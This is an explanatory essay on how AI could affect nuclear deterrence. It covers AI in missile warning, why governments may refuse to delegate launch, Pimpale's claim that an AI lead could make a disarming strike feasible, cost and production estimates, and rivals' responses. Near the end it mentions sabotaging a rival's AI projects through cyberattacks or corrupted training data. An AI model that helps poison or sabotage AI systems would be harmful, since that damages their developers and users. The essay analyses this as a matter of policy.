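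Calibration could also be unusually hard to achieve in missile warning. People learn a system's limits by using it, but no officer has experienced a real nuclear attack. If developers replace the model every few months, users have to relearn some of those limits. Horowitz thinks training would help. He considers the situation most dangerous when a military is enthusiastic enough about a system to deploy it while serious safety problems remain.

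In his account, if better sensors make a state doubt that its weapons would survive, the state may also become more willing to take risks with AI in its own warning and launch systems.

### Why governments may refuse to delegate launch

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. An opponent could manipulate the machine's inputs, and there have been no nuclear wars to train it on. Above all, political leaders do not want to give up the most important decision they could face. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

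Published requests would not reveal a secret programme, so that study is only moderate evidence. Soviet history gives the argument some support, because former officials said the leadership had considered and rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter. A leader who expected to die in the first minutes of a war might choose differently, which is why Horowitz treats vulnerable states as the most likely exceptions.

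In AI Frontiers' view, the main danger is that AI will lead people to make worse choices, through arms races, misjudgements and faster weapons. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 per cent of the American total of 3,700. Few leaders would feel safe with 16 per cent of a rival's AI capability, because many believe that whoever is ahead in AI will win everything. AI Frontiers would therefore prioritise limits on hypersonic weapons over promises about launch decisions. This argument is persuasive about formal delegation, but it separates human and machine decisions too sharply, because a president may make the final choice after software has selected most of the information.

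### The claim that an AI lead could end mutual deterrence

A newer argument is that AI could change the nuclear balance by speeding up military research. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed version:

- A disarming strike has been out of reach because it costs too much, not because it is physically impossible.
- AI will automate most of the intellectual work that makes military hardware expensive.
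- At first only the leading country will benefit, so its rivals will not be able to keep up.
- A large lead in AI could therefore make a disarming strike feasible.

The argument turns on the cost-exchange ratio, which for missile defence is:

*cost-exchange ratio = cost of stopping one more missile / cost of building that missile*

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses the arms race. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to that of the missile. The defence would win if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold reduction.

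By his own figures, even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales for 21 to 22 per cent, and production for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of only about two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by 68 to 80 per cent.

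Pimpale replies that production includes a lot of office work and overpriced components. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He attributes much of the difference to testing and to research costs spread over few units. Mass production would lower those costs per unit even without AI. For a very large order, materials, factories and rocket launches would probably matter more than design.

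### What an attacker would have to build and test

Pimpale's proposals for hardware would also have to work together.

| Task | Proposed method | What the attacker could not test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Submarine missiles on low paths that cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes, and cyberattacks | How the opponent's leaders and crews would react |
| Find submarines | Radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones | Tracking every submarine until the moment of attack |
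| Find mobile launchers | Radar satellites | Decoys and hiding places saved for war |
| Destroy silos | More accurate missiles | Hundreds of nearly simultaneous strikes |
| Stop surviving missiles | About 100,000 interceptors in orbit | A real salvo with unfamiliar decoys |

If each of the five tasks had a 95 per cent chance of success and failures were independent, the whole attack would succeed only 77 per cent of the time. Pimpale also lists overcoming the taboo on using nuclear weapons as a political requirement. He thinks accurate missiles with very small warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

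Some physical limits on detecting submarines would remain even if costs fell. Clouds block satellite lasers, and a slow, deep submarine leaves no waves that radar can detect. The premise that only cost has prevented a disarming strike is therefore doubtful for submarines, though cheap underwater drones might partly compensate for these limits.

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise attack most feasible in peacetime, because most mobile launchers are then at their bases and most missile submarines are in port. But the attack he describes also relies on missile defence to stop any missiles that survive, and nobody could hide its 100,000 interceptors in orbit. An attacker might disguise some as ordinary satellites, but if the opponent became suspicious, it could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers before the system was ready.

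### Faster design and slower production

Pimpale expected AI strong enough for this work to arrive in the mid-2030s, and estimated that the leading country would need another two to five years to build the hardware. More recent forecasts of AI progress give much earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that another group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

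If sufficiently capable AI arrives in 2028, Pimpale's estimate would put the finished hardware between 2030 and 2033. But the forecasts are about AI, and it takes more than good designs to deploy weapons:

*time to deployment = design time / speed-up + production time + testing time*

Suppose a programme normally needs four years of design, five of production and three of testing. If AI made design ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 years to 8.4, and a programme that started in 2028 would finish in 2036. To finish within five years, AI would also have to cut production and testing time by more than 40 per cent. It might do some of this by improving factories and replacing physical tests with simulations, but a simulation cannot reveal countermeasures that nobody has thought of.

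Production would be especially slow because so many interceptors are needed. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the country fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming independent failures. Building 100,000 space interceptors in five years would mean finishing about 55 a day. That is roughly 17 times as fast as SpaceX expanded Starlink, which took about five years to reach 5,800 working satellites. If each interceptor lasted five years, production would have to continue at the same rate indefinitely to replace them.

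### How rivals could respond

The length of a country's lead in AI may matter more than the date when powerful AI arrives. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally capable AI long before the United States finished two to five years of construction, and China's costs would fall too. He thinks the lead could grow, because a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes this plausible, but does not show that one country will pull away from another. Russia has no comparable AI industry and could fall much further behind, although it already has a very large nuclear arsenal.

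A rival would not need equally good AI to respond. Lalwani points out that it could use decoys or attack satellites, and Winter-Levy adds that it could choose delivery methods that missile defences cannot stop, such as underwater vehicles or smuggling. It could also build more missiles, though Pimpale warns that each one might cost more than the leading country would spend to defeat it. Destroying the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may instruct their commanders to retaliate if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed.

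Winter-Levy thinks the effect on deterrence depends on whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. He and Lalwani accept that extremely rapid progress could change their conclusions. Rivals could see a fleet of interceptors under construction but might never notice software that made better use of existing intelligence. Such software could leave them vulnerable for a short period without any new hardware. To exploit that period, however, a government would have to trust the software, revise its war plans and accept the risk of retaliation if the software was wrong.

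Leaders have not always used a nuclear advantage when they had one. When the United States had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, it did not attack the Soviet Union. According to Pimpale, a secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, and no attack followed. These cases are evidence of restraint, but they do not show what a leader would do if they believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

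A treaty could limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would agree, because it would give up an advantage. It might have more reason to agree if its lead were short or if it feared what its rivals would do in the meantime. Those rivals could try to sabotage its AI projects through cyberattacks or by corrupting training data. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to use the threat of such sabotage to keep the great powers in check. They call this "mutually-assured AI malfunction".

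Sabotage would work best early, before the leading country had trained its most capable models, so a rival would have to act before it knew whether the weapons it feared could be built. An attack on data centres could also start the war the rival was trying to prevent.
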